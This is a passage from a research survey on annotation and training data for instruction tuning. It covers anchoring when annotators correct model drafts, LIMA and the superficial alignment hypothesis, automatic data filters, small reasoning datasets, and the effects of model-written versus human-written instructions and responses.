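Crowdworkers may be unusually ready to accept suggestions. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) studied five trained annotators doing a much more detailed task, FrameNet annotation, which links words to "frames", or types of situation, and marks the participants. In "Mark was running home", for example, "running" evokes a frame of movement, with Mark as the mover and home as the goal. The annotators first worked from scratch and then corrected a program's output for different sentences. The sample contained 311 sentences.

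The annotators accepted only 6.6% of the program's annotations unchanged, deleted 19.7%, and corrected most of the rest. Average time per sentence fell from 15.0 to 13.0 minutes, but they were slower with the program's output on seven of the twelve documents. They always worked from scratch first, so practice may explain some of the saving. Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder ran a similar experiment in 2009 and found no significant effect on time, though quality improved.

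Belcavello and colleagues also found that, with pre-annotation, annotators used more distinct frames per document (81 compared with 68) and annotated more of the sentences. The number of distinct frames per sentence hardly changed (3.7 compared with 3.8), so the program seems mainly to have drawn attention to sentences and words that people had skipped, rather than to have broadened their thinking.

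Annotations were slightly less complete when annotators started from the program's output. They marked 90.7% of the participants that the guidelines required, compared with 95.8% when they worked alone. The program marked only 34.2%, partly because it couldn't mark participants that a sentence only implies. Annotators correcting a draft can easily overlook what it omits.

### Designs meant to reduce anchoring

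The most direct remedy is to have annotators answer before they see the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this for labels on short texts in several languages, and the model's output then revealed some labels that people had missed. *SciPaths* (2026) used the same order for a longer task, tracing which earlier work a scientific paper depends on. Experts drafted their own analysis and could then use a model to check for omissions or help with wording.

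Showing annotators the model's answer only after they have written their own protects their first judgment but loses most of the time savings, since they have already done the work. The model's answer then serves as a check, which is useful when people often overlook things. Annotators can still revise their answers towards the model's, so measuring this effect requires keeping both the first and final versions.

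Another approach is to show annotators two conflicting answers, so they cannot accept everything they see. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used two models to transcribe entries from French medical directories. If the models agreed, the system accepted the answer; otherwise, a person saw both versions next to the original page. A second pair of models and another person repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled the remaining differences. In a test on one page of 380 fields, the two people corrected 18% and 26% of the fields, and the final word error rate was 0.3%.

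Yi argues that showing annotators conflicting answers reduces anchoring, but doesn't compare this with showing them a single suggestion. The design also leaves out the cases where anchoring would do the most harm, because nobody checks an answer when both models make the same mistake. In the test, one pair of models added the same letter to a surname and the system accepted it. The person checking the second pair chose the same misspelling, so the final reviewer never saw it. In a larger run, a check of 60 automatically accepted fields found no errors, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5%.

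An annotator who saw two drafts of the deposit email with different deadlines would at least know to look up the law. But drafts also differ in wording, so the annotator would have to spot the conflicting deadlines among dozens of unimportant differences.

The effort of correcting a suggestion can discourage people from rejecting it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators corrected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right value themselves. It recommends having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. Annotators who were more sceptical of AI also missed fewer errors, so developers could consider attitudes to AI when choosing reviewers.

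*HelpSteer3* (2025) used a similar division of labour for full responses. Three to five annotators commented on each model response, and people from a separate pool used the comments to edit it. An annotator who notices that the deadline in the email is made up can say so without having to find the correct one. But several people have to read every response, so this costs more than having a single annotator edit it, as Meta did for Llama 3.

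Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing annotators the model's confidence or several alternatives. In MILO's first study, everyone who saw suggestions also saw confidence scores, so the study can't show whether the scores helped.

### Why some suggestions save time

Two more experiments help explain the mixed results. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), eight people labelled the opinions expressed in short texts, and suggestions cut the time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors answered patients' questions. They took 52.0 seconds per answer when writing from scratch, 27.9 when editing a model's draft directly, and 46.4 when telling the model what to change. The largest differences between the experiments come from what people had to do with a suggestion:

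| Task | Change in time | What people did with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, Menini and colleagues | −52% | Picked and edited one turn at a time |
| Medical answers, *Editing with AI* | −46% | Edited a draft directly |
| Opinion labels, *AnnoABSA* | −30% | Confirmed or changed labels |
| Frames and participants, Belcavello and colleagues | −13% | Corrected most of a detailed structure |
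| Comment labels, Wang and colleagues | −12% | Confirmed or changed pre-selected answers |
| Answers about images, Wang and colleagues | +23% | Read a long answer, then wrote their own |
| Themes in conversations, Schroeder and colleagues | +17% to +68% | Compared suggestions with their own reading |

In writing tasks, suggestions save the most time when the annotator can check the text quickly and keep it. A doctor can quickly see whether a short answer is right, and editing it replaces most of the typing. The image annotators had to check a long answer and then write a new one. For detailed structures, the saving depends on how much of the draft annotators can keep, and FrameNet's annotators kept little of it intact. For subjective labels, suggestions save hardly any typing, since choosing a theme takes one click. Annotators spend most of their time reading and deciding, and a suggestion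 gives them one more opinion to consider.

The comparison is rough because the models, annotators and pay also differed. For instance, the doctors knew the subject, while crowdworkers checking a legal email might take as long as MILO's annotators did.

Most of the evidence on anchoring comes from labelling. The overlap figures from Schroeder and colleagues, the completeness scores for FrameNet and the correction rates in *Bias in the Loop* all concern choices from a fixed set or short values, and may not carry over to written responses. An annotator can reject a label but will usually keep parts of a draft email, so the model could influence tone, length and structure even when the annotator corrects every fact. Writing also gives people more chances to notice a problem. Doctors, for example, replaced vague statements and added practical advice that the model had left out, such as avoiding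 sunlight and dust after surgery.

The closest evidence for written responses is that MILO's annotators repeated some of the model's invented details. To measure this for instruction data, a developer could plant known mistakes, such as a false legal deadline, in draft emails and count how many remain after annotators edit them. A second group would write the same emails without drafts or a chatbot, to show how often people make those mistakes on their own.

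## Training experiments on the number and quality of examples

The time an annotator spends on each example matters much less if a model needs only a thousand examples. LIMA, a 2023 Meta project, suggested that a thousand carefully chosen and written examples could be enough. Later experiments support this for some tasks and some base models, but their results differ on which parts of the careful work help.

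### LIMA: a thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from community websites:

- 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Half came from technical and scientific sites and half from others, such as cooking and travel.
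- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, with the title as the instruction.
- 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts.

The researchers wrote another 200 instructions and responses themselves. They took the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language-processing tasks, and edited some to match their own style.

A program filtered the Stack Exchange data, taking the highest-rated questions from across the sites and keeping the top answer only if it scored at least 10. It dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers written in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. The researchers picked the Reddit stories by hand because readers there often prefer jokes to helpful replies.

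The researchers aimed for a uniform tone in the responses they wrote themselves. Many acknowledge the request before answering it, so a reply to the tenant might begin "Here is a polite email you could send to your landlord." Preliminary experiments suggested that this consistency improved the model, but Zhou and colleagues give no figures.

The researchers wrote responses totaling about 67,000 tokens, or 9% of the dataset. The wikiHow articles make up almost half. Volunteers had therefore already written most of the text for other readers, and the researchers mainly selected it. Zhou and colleagues still describe the mental effort as significant and hard to scale up.

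Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with responses by DaVinci003.

The test was somewhat favourable to LIMA. Members of the same research team wrote 230 of the 300 prompts, and they had been in contact with the colleagues who wrote the training examples. However, the researchers also rated 20 responses to requests unlike anything in the training data, and judged 45% excellent and 20% failures. The results for 50 random responses were similar (50% and 12%), though both samples are small.

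### What the ablations separate

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effect of diversity by comparing a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with one trained on 2,000 wikiHow examples, where every instruction is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The researchers acknowledge that the two sources also differ in other ways. In the LIMA dataset, for instance, wikiHow responses are more than three times as long as Stack Exchange responses.

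In LIMA, training on filtered rather than unfiltered Stack Exchange answers raised the average grade of the model's responses by 0.5 points. But the filter selected for votes, length and an impersonal style together, so it is unclear whether removing bad answers or keeping one style made the difference. The grading instructions also reserved the top grade for responses with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, which short answers are less likely to have.

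Increasing the number of filtered examples up to 16-fold did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's responses. All the examples came from Stack Exchange, so this shows only that more examples of the same kind didn't raise those ratings.

Adding a few examples of a kind missing from the training data had a large effect. LIMA's training data had no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The researchers wrote ten of the dialogues and adapted the rest from Stack Exchange comments. Similarly, adding six examples with set formats helped LIMA write documents, such as marketing plans, with the requested sections. These were informal tests, but they suggest that annotators' time is most useful when spent on kinds of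 request the dataset lacks.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. If this is right, a small dataset should be enough, and Meta, which stopped at 27,540 written examples for Llama 2, seems to have collected more than it needed.

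*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction-following, and questions that take several steps (such as naming the father of the artist with a given hit song). Performance rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. Under this formula, each additional example helps less, but performance keeps improving beyond a thousand examples.

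GPT-4o sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew. The hypothesis therefore describes style well but not reasoning.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better response:

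| Task | Correct, LIMA examples | Correct, task examples | Judge preferred LIMA copy | Judge preferred task copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On both tests, training on the task produced far higher accuracy than training on LIMA, which is unsurprising because LIMA has few examples of this kind. More surprisingly, in mathematics the judge nearly always preferred the model that was usually wrong, apparently because that model's responses read more like a chatbot's. On the multi-step questions, the judge mostly preferred the more accurate model.

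A developer who relied on this judge would have discarded the mathematics data that tripled accuracy. The judge was misleading on one task but not the other, so a fixed correction to the win rate would not solve the problem. To find out whether better data has made a model more accurate, developers need questions with known answers or reviewers who check the facts.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute comes partly from vague terms. They define the complexity of a task T, for a given model θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model and scores at least δ:

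C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program may contain training examples, changes to the model's weights, or a prompt, all of which count toward its length. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when it can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers report the shortest they found. For some of their tasks (mathematics, translation and instruction-following), 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But getting the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. Both sides can therefore be right, because a pretrained model needs little information to become good at a task but much more to reach its best.

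This definition measures the length of the final program but not the work of producing it. A thousand random examples therefore count the same as a thousand that someone spent weeks choosing, if they take up the same space.

Two other papers limit the hypothesis further. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports interventions inside models at different stages of training and concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text but not for the model as a whole. Later training changed how models used those representations to answer questions, which affected the quality of their judgments. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT can teach a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced on its own, if the demonstrations are good enough. An expert's answer is therefore most valuable where the model couldn't have written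 it.

### Filtering without people

Curating LIMA took a lot of human effort, so other researchers tried to automate the curation. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on these beat one trained on the full dataset, according to GPT-4, and beat one trained on 9,000 random examples. Three people then compared responses to 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered data won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times.

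The amount of good data still mattered, as models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples did worse than the model trained on all 9,229. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test were also about two points lower than with the full dataset. The filter had removed 88% of the programming examples, compared with 82% of the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues blame this for weaker programming skills. Meta's filter for Llama 3 had a similar flaw, since it removed mostly difficult requests.

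Chen and colleagues also applied the filter to the employee-written Dolly dataset. Only 2,996 of the 15,000 examples (20%) passed, compared with 18% for Alpaca. The model trained on them again did better than one trained on the full dataset. By ChatGPT's standard, the human-written data was hardly cleaner than the synthetic data. ChatGPT may have marked down people's short or informal answers, but many of the answers were probably poor, given Dolly's other known faults.

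Selecting examples by response length is a much simpler filter that also works. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model won 46.3% of comparisons against a model trained on LIMA's examples and lost 28.3%. In 425 human judgments, it beat a model trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time, even though the raters were told to ignore length.

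ChatGPT had given most of these long examples a score of 3.5, so *AlpaGasus* would have discarded them. Training on the examples chosen by either filter worked better than training on the full dataset, even though the two selections had little overlap, so it is doubtful that either filter identifies quality in general. Judges' frequent preference for long answers may not explain the whole result, because the LIMA-trained model's responses were about as long. Zhao and colleagues suggest that longer examples contain more to learn and are harder to memorise.

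These experiments started from datasets of around 50,000 examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that filters did much less well on larger collections. It tested six methods that don't need a stronger model as a judge, using one collection of over a million examples and another of 440,000. Each method chose 10,000 examples, and none did significantly better than random choice. Most of the quality-based methods did better when the examples were sorted into clusters by topic and some were chosen from every cluster. For one of these methods, this raised the average score of Llama 3 8B from 47.6 to 52.5. Choosing long examples from each cluster raised Llama 3's scores above those of every random sample, but didn't help Qwen2 7B.

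Xia and colleagues also found that training on a small dataset can lower scores. Llama 3 averaged 53.0 when trained on 10,000 random examples from the larger collection and 57.2 when trained on all of it. For Qwen2, a stronger base model, the difference was only 1.6 points.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found that several methods for selecting training examples did worse when choosing from 5.8 million examples instead of 200,000. Another method, RDS+, did better with the larger pool. It uses the base model's internal representations to find examples similar to a few sample questions from the target task. With 10,000 examples selected for each task, models averaged 50.5 across seven tests, compared with about 41 for random selection. When RDS+ selected 326,000 examples for all seven tests together, the resulting model also beat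 Tülu 2, whose developers had chosen a mixture of the same size themselves.

### Small and large datasets for reasoning

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested LIMA's idea on difficult mathematics, where a response includes pages of working. The researchers started with tens of millions of problems, used models to remove those that were too easy, and ended up with 817. They collected solutions from human experts and models, and studied the correct ones to decide what a good solution looks like. They then used rules and a language model to apply those criteria.

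Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose 1,000 of 59,000 problems for difficulty, variety and clean formatting, with solutions by Google's Gemini. Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and reported results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems:

| Training data for a 32-billion-parameter model | Examples | AIME 2024 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath sample | 100,000 | 6.5% | Ye and colleagues |
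| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | Ye and colleagues |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 800,000 | 72.6% | Muennighoff and colleagues |

Small differences between the two papers' scores mean little, since the unmodified Qwen model scored 16.5% in one and 26.7% in the other. But training on 817 examples clearly gave better results than training on 100,000 with uncurated solutions, and the model trained on 800,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 did better than either small-data model.

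Choosing problems carefully mattered in both projects. Training on all 59,000 s1 problems brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. Training on 1,000 problems chosen at random, only for variety or only for length gave scores around 30% lower on average. Ye and colleagues found that replacing 500 easy problems with 500 competition problems raised the AIME score by 16 points. For the same set of problems, training on the best-organised and best-checked solutions gave a score about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

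The base model mattered even more. The older Qwen1.5 scored only 10.0% after training on the same LIMO data. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on much more mathematics, and the version both teams used had already been instruction-tuned, so the 817 examples came after training on a great deal of other data.

The results were different for smaller models. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over a thousand experiments to design OpenThoughts 3, a dataset of 1.2 million examples. Models with 7 billion parameters did better when trained on this dataset than on LIMO or an improved version of s1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also notes that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best with larger models.

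Some of the advantage of small datasets may come from repetition. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), many passes over a small reasoning dataset beat fewer passes over a larger one when the number of training steps is fixed. A comparison that gives both datasets the same number of steps therefore favours the small one regardless of how carefully people chose its examples.

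*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) raises a similar doubt. It trained a model on about 1,000 minimally filtered examples and added persona descriptions to the prompts in both training and testing. The model scored about 22 points higher on AIME 2025 than one trained on a million examples. The personas make it hard to say how much the small dataset contributed, but careful filtering can't explain the gain.

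As of late 2026, the claim that less is more holds under certain conditions. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to bring out reasoning and that adding more sometimes does harm. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) show mathematically that a small selected dataset can beat the full one, depending on the amount and quality of the data. Large datasets remain better for small models and have produced some of the strongest results for large ones.

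### Prompts, answers or style

Of the three kinds of human effort in LIMA, the evidence is strongest for choosing the prompts. That choice made a difference in LIMA's own ablations, in the clustering experiments, and in the selection of problems for LIMO and s1. But s1 also showed that variety alone isn't enough, and too much can hurt. Guha and colleagues got better results from the one or two best sources of questions than from mixing eight or sixteen. The most useful prompts seem to be those that resemble tasks the model will face but can't yet do well.

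Removing bad answers helps when there are many of them, as in Alpaca and Dolly, but it helps less when a strong model wrote the answers. Guha and colleagues tried many ways to filter out wrong answers and found no significant benefit from any. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct. A long solution can demonstrate useful methods even if the final number is wrong, but this does not justify keeping bad answers such as a deposit email with a false deadline.

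The evidence is weakest for keeping responses in one style. LIMA filtered examples by style and other criteria together, and the evidence that its uniform tone helped comes from preliminary experiments without published figures. The later SCAR project did measure style consistency directly. Since improvements in formatting level off after about 100 examples, annotators may not need to write many responses to establish a style.

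People also don't have to choose every prompt. Models did most of the sorting for LIMO and s1, using criteria that the researchers set. RDS+ searches millions of examples automatically, but it needs tens to hundreds of sample questions to define the target, and someone has to choose those.

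## Training experiments that replace human text with model text

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose among existing examples. In others, they change only who writes the instructions or only who writes the responses. The student (the model in training) usually improves when a capable model writes the responses instead of people and the instructions stay the same. Fewer clean tests have compared sources of instructions with one model writing all the responses, but in those, requests from real people have produced better results.

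### The same questions with three sets of answers

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, fine-tuned models on three versions of each response. A person wrote the first. A model wrote the second, the "referenced" response, by rewriting the person's answer while keeping its meaning. The model wrote the third, the "direct" response, from the instruction alone. A referenced version of the deposit email would make the person's argument in the model's sentences, while a direct version might make a different argument.

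The referenced version lets them separate two parts of style:

- Linguistic form is how a response is put together, apart from its meaning: sentence structure, transitional phrases, punctuation, headings and bullet points.
- Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is for that instruction. To a question about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 predictably offers merge sort or quicksort, while people sometimes suggest curiosities such as Stooge sort.

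Rewriting changes the form but leaves most of the surprisal as it was. Li and colleagues estimate surprisal with perplexity, which for a response of n tokens is

PPL(y | x) = exp(−[log P(y₁ | x) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)] / n)

Perplexity is the SFT loss per token, converted into a number of options. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were as uncertain for the average token as if there were four equally likely options. Li and colleagues measure form partly by the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A dataset is consistent if such values vary little between responses, so they report standard deviations.

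The instructions came from LIMA and from coding questions on Stack Exchange. Li and colleagues dropped examples whose rewrite had drifted too far from the original in surprisal, which left 407 of LIMA's 1,000 and 944 of 10,000 coding questions. They trained Llama 3 8B on the first set and Code Llama 7B on the second, with three different teachers:

| Who wrote the responses | Coding: rated correctness | Coding: Pass@1 | LIMA: rated correctness | LIMA: win rate |
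|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.70 | 26.56 | 4.14 | 1.93 |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting people's answers | 3.70 | 29.82 | 4.00 | 3.64 |
| GPT-3.5, directly | 3.45 | 31.00 | 4.16 | 5.67 |
| Llama 2 70B, rewriting | 3.54 | 29.82 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| Llama 2 70B, directly | 2.71 | 30.89 | 4.22 | 6.25 |
| Llama 2 13B, rewriting | 2.68 | 26.61 | 3.89 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 13B, directly | 1.70 | 26.42 | 3.48 | 6.22 |

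Pass@1 is the percentage of programming problems a model solves on the first attempt, here averaged over four programming languages. GPT-4 rated the correctness of 100 responses from each dataset.

The student model learned more from people's answers after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them. Rewriting alone produced about three quarters of the improvement in coding and a little under half on LIMA. GPT-3.5 may have improved more than the wording, since GPT-4 rated its coding rewrites slightly more helpful than the originals (3.44 compared with 3.29). The further gain from direct answers is harder to attribute to predictable content. On LIMA, the standard deviation of perplexity fell from 1.53 for people's answers to 0.64 for direct ones, but in coding it barely changed (0.33 to 0.30).

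The gain disappeared when the teacher model was poor. Llama 2 13B's direct coding answers were about as uniform in form as GPT-3.5's, but many were wrong, and the student trained on them performed about as well as the one trained on people's answers. Only a large drop in correctness had this effect. Llama 2 70B's direct answers scored a full point lower than people's, but the student trained on them still did better than the one trained on people's answers.

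### How much the judge's taste explains

The win rates on LIMA are all very low because the baseline was a GPT-4 model, so the ratios between them make the differences look large. The student won about one comparison in 18 when trained on GPT-3.5's direct answers, compared with one in 52 when trained on people's answers. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which according to Li and colleagues agrees with human verdicts slightly more often than people agree with each other (67.5% compared with 65.7%). The win rate corrects for answer length but not for headings and bullet points.

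The results for Llama 2 13B give the most reason to doubt the judge's verdicts. GPT-4 rated the model's direct answers to LIMA's prompts clearly less correct and less helpful than people's, yet the student trained on them won more than three times as often as the one trained on people's answers. If the verdicts had depended mainly on substance, the weaker answers should have hurt the student's results. In coding, where tests decide the score, the same teacher brought no gain. This isn't proof, because the drop in rated correctness was much smaller on LIMA than in coding. Most likely, model-written answers bring a real benefit of a few points, as the coding scores suggest, and the judge's bias toward a chatbot's style enlarged it on the open-ended prompts.

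### Why model-written answers are easier to learn

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, avoided judges by using problems with checkable answers. They took questions for which people had written full solutions, had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on each version. The mathematics and common-sense sets had 1,000 questions each, and the programming sets had fewer. Mistral's scores on new questions of the same kind were:

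| Task | Before training | Trained on human solutions | Trained on GPT-4's | Trained on Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 41.3% | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 18.5% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 50.4% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | – | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | – | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |

Training Mistral on a thousand human-written solutions to school mathematics problems barely improved its score, while training it on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised the score by 18 points. Llama 2 gained less. Its scores with model-written solutions were 6 to 7 points higher than with human ones in school mathematics, and less than 3 points higher in algebra. Across two student models, two teacher models and five tasks, training on model-written text gave better results in 19 of 20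 comparisons.

Training on human answers also did more damage to other skills. Mistral's school mathematics score fell from 41.3% to 25.8% after training on people's explanations of the common-sense questions, but rose to 46.2% when the model was trained on GPT-4's explanations instead.

A common explanation is that models spell out more steps than people do. Ren and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 for more detail. In algebra, human solutions averaged 162 tokens and GPT-4's ordinary answers about 330. Two more detailed versions averaged 452 and 484 tokens, but Mistral scored 23.9% and 22.3% after training on them, compared with 30.2% after training on the ordinary answers. Some detail may help, but adding more does not always improve results.

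Ren and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Before any training, both students assigned much lower perplexity to model-written answers, even those from a different model, than to human ones. This could matter because when a person's phrasing is improbable to the student, much of the SFT loss comes from the wording, and training adjusts the student to imitate the wording as well as the reasoning. To remove the advantage of a stronger teacher, Ren and colleagues also had models rewrite the human solutions without outside help. They conclude that familiarity "significantly impacts learning performance". However, both students were already chat models and had probably trained on a lot of text in the style of the model-written answers, which might be less familiar to a base model.

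The effects of familiarity and consistency are hard to separate because model-written answers tend to have both. Li and colleagues found that selecting training examples for consistent style worked better than selecting the responses with the lowest perplexity, which is some evidence that consistency matters more.

### A ranker for consistent answers

The selection tool that Li and colleagues built, also called SCAR, is a small neural network that gives each instruction-response pair a score R(x, y). It learns from instructions that have a direct answer d, a referenced answer r and a human answer h. The main part of its loss is

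max(0, α − R(x, d) + R(x, r)) + max(0, α − R(x, r) + R(x, h)) + max(0, α − R(x, d) + R(x, h))

Each term is zero when the more consistent kind of response outscores the other by at least the margin α. With α = 1, a direct answer scoring 2.0 and a human answer scoring 1.6 would add 0.6. A pair counts only if GPT-3.5 rated both responses above a quality threshold. Without this condition, a ranker trained on Llama 2 13B's answers tended to pick examples that were consistent but wrong or unhelpful.

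OLMo 7B had a win rate of 5.64% after training on 5,000 examples that the ranker selected from a mixture of 320,000, compared with 3.86% after training on the whole mixture. The examples it selected from Dolly varied less in form and perplexity than the full dataset but had about the same rated quality. When a single model had written all the responses, the ranker beat other selection methods by only 1 to 3 points, because there was little inconsistency to remove.

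The ranker learns to reward resemblance to one model's answers, and consistency is only part of that resemblance. The human answers in these experiments came from many authors, so they were bound to vary. Neither team reports a comparison with a single trained writer following a strict style guide, whose answers would be consistent without sounding like a chatbot's. Such a comparison would show whether consistency or sounding like a chatbot matters.

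### How a model comes up with requests

Replacing the people who write instructions takes more ingenuity, because a model can't simply respond to a prompt that doesn't exist yet. Self-Instruct, from 2022, solves this with a loop:

1. People write a small pool of tasks (175 in Alpaca's case).
2. A program draws a few tasks from the pool, shows them to a model as examples, and asks for new ones.
3. A filter discards new tasks that are too similar to existing ones.
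4. The model writes a response to each remaining task.
5. The new tasks join the pool, and the loop starts again.

Alpaca's 52,000 examples were generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, or about 300 generated examples per seed. If none of the seeds resembles a request for a letter to a landlord, the process may never generate one.

Magpie, a later method, needs no seeds. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Magpie gives the model only the start of this text, ending with the marker for the user's turn, and the model continues with a plausible user message. The program then adds the marker for the assistant's turn, and the model answers the message it wrote. Random sampling makes each run different, and filters remove poor results. Since SFT doesn't teach a model to write requests, this ability presumably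 comes from pretraining.

Magpie's requests are much shorter than those real users send. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *HSS-Synth* that inputs average 33 tokens in Magpie and 400 in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Real users paste in contracts, error messages and half-finished essays, which a model is less likely to make up.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FANNO*, took their variety from web documents instead. The pipeline filters 500,000 documents down to 6% of them. A model then writes about 1,000 seed instructions based on 200 documents, following tags for task type and difficulty. To write more, it sees a new document along with a few existing instructions, which it has to match in quality but not in format. The pipeline picks those examples by a score borrowed from research on exploration:

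score(s) = average quality of s + C × √(2 ln N / nₛ)

where N is the number of rounds so far, nₛ is how often the pipeline has already used instruction s, and C sets the balance. The second term favours instructions that have rarely had a turn, so the same few favourites don't shape the whole dataset. "Quality" here mostly means length, which is a crude stand-in.

Llama 2 7B scored 5.11 on MT-Bench after training on FANNO's data and 4.96 after training on Self-Instruct's, with the same Mistral teacher for both. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10, so a gap of 0.15 means little. The result suggests that a pipeline can omit human seed tasks without measurably lowering the score, although people still wrote the documents and tags that FANNO uses.

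### Real requests against invented ones

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of human instructions in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between real users and 25 chatbots. After removing toxic conversations and duplicates, they kept the user's first message from each, which gave 453,889 instructions. They replaced the original replies with new ones from Llama 3.1 405B, then made a second dataset with replies from Gemma 2 27B.

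Magpie datasets by the same two teachers already existed, so the comparison could isolate the instructions. Ma and colleagues cut their own datasets to the size of Magpie's and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each:

| Examples | Teacher | MT-Bench, Magpie's instructions | MT-Bench, human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama 3.1 405B | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| 200,000 | Gemma 2 27B | 5.82 | 6.50 |
| 300,000 | Llama 3.1 70B for Magpie, 405B for the human set | 6.40 | 6.54 |

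The gaps in the first two rows, 0.59 and 0.68, are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs of the test. The third row is less informative because the human set had a stronger teacher.

Selection may account for part of the advantage. Ma and colleagues used a model to score the responses and kept the best, so the 49,052 human instructions are those whose responses scored in the top 11%. The Magpie sets in the last two rows had also passed a similar filter, though perhaps a looser one. MT-Bench also comes from the research group that collected the conversations, and its questions may resemble those that visitors to the group's website tend to ask.

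The choice of teacher mattered much more than the source of the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 when trained on the same users' requests with the original replies from 2023, even though Ma and colleagues had kept only the best reply to each request. It scored 6.82 when trained with the new replies from Llama 3.1 405B.

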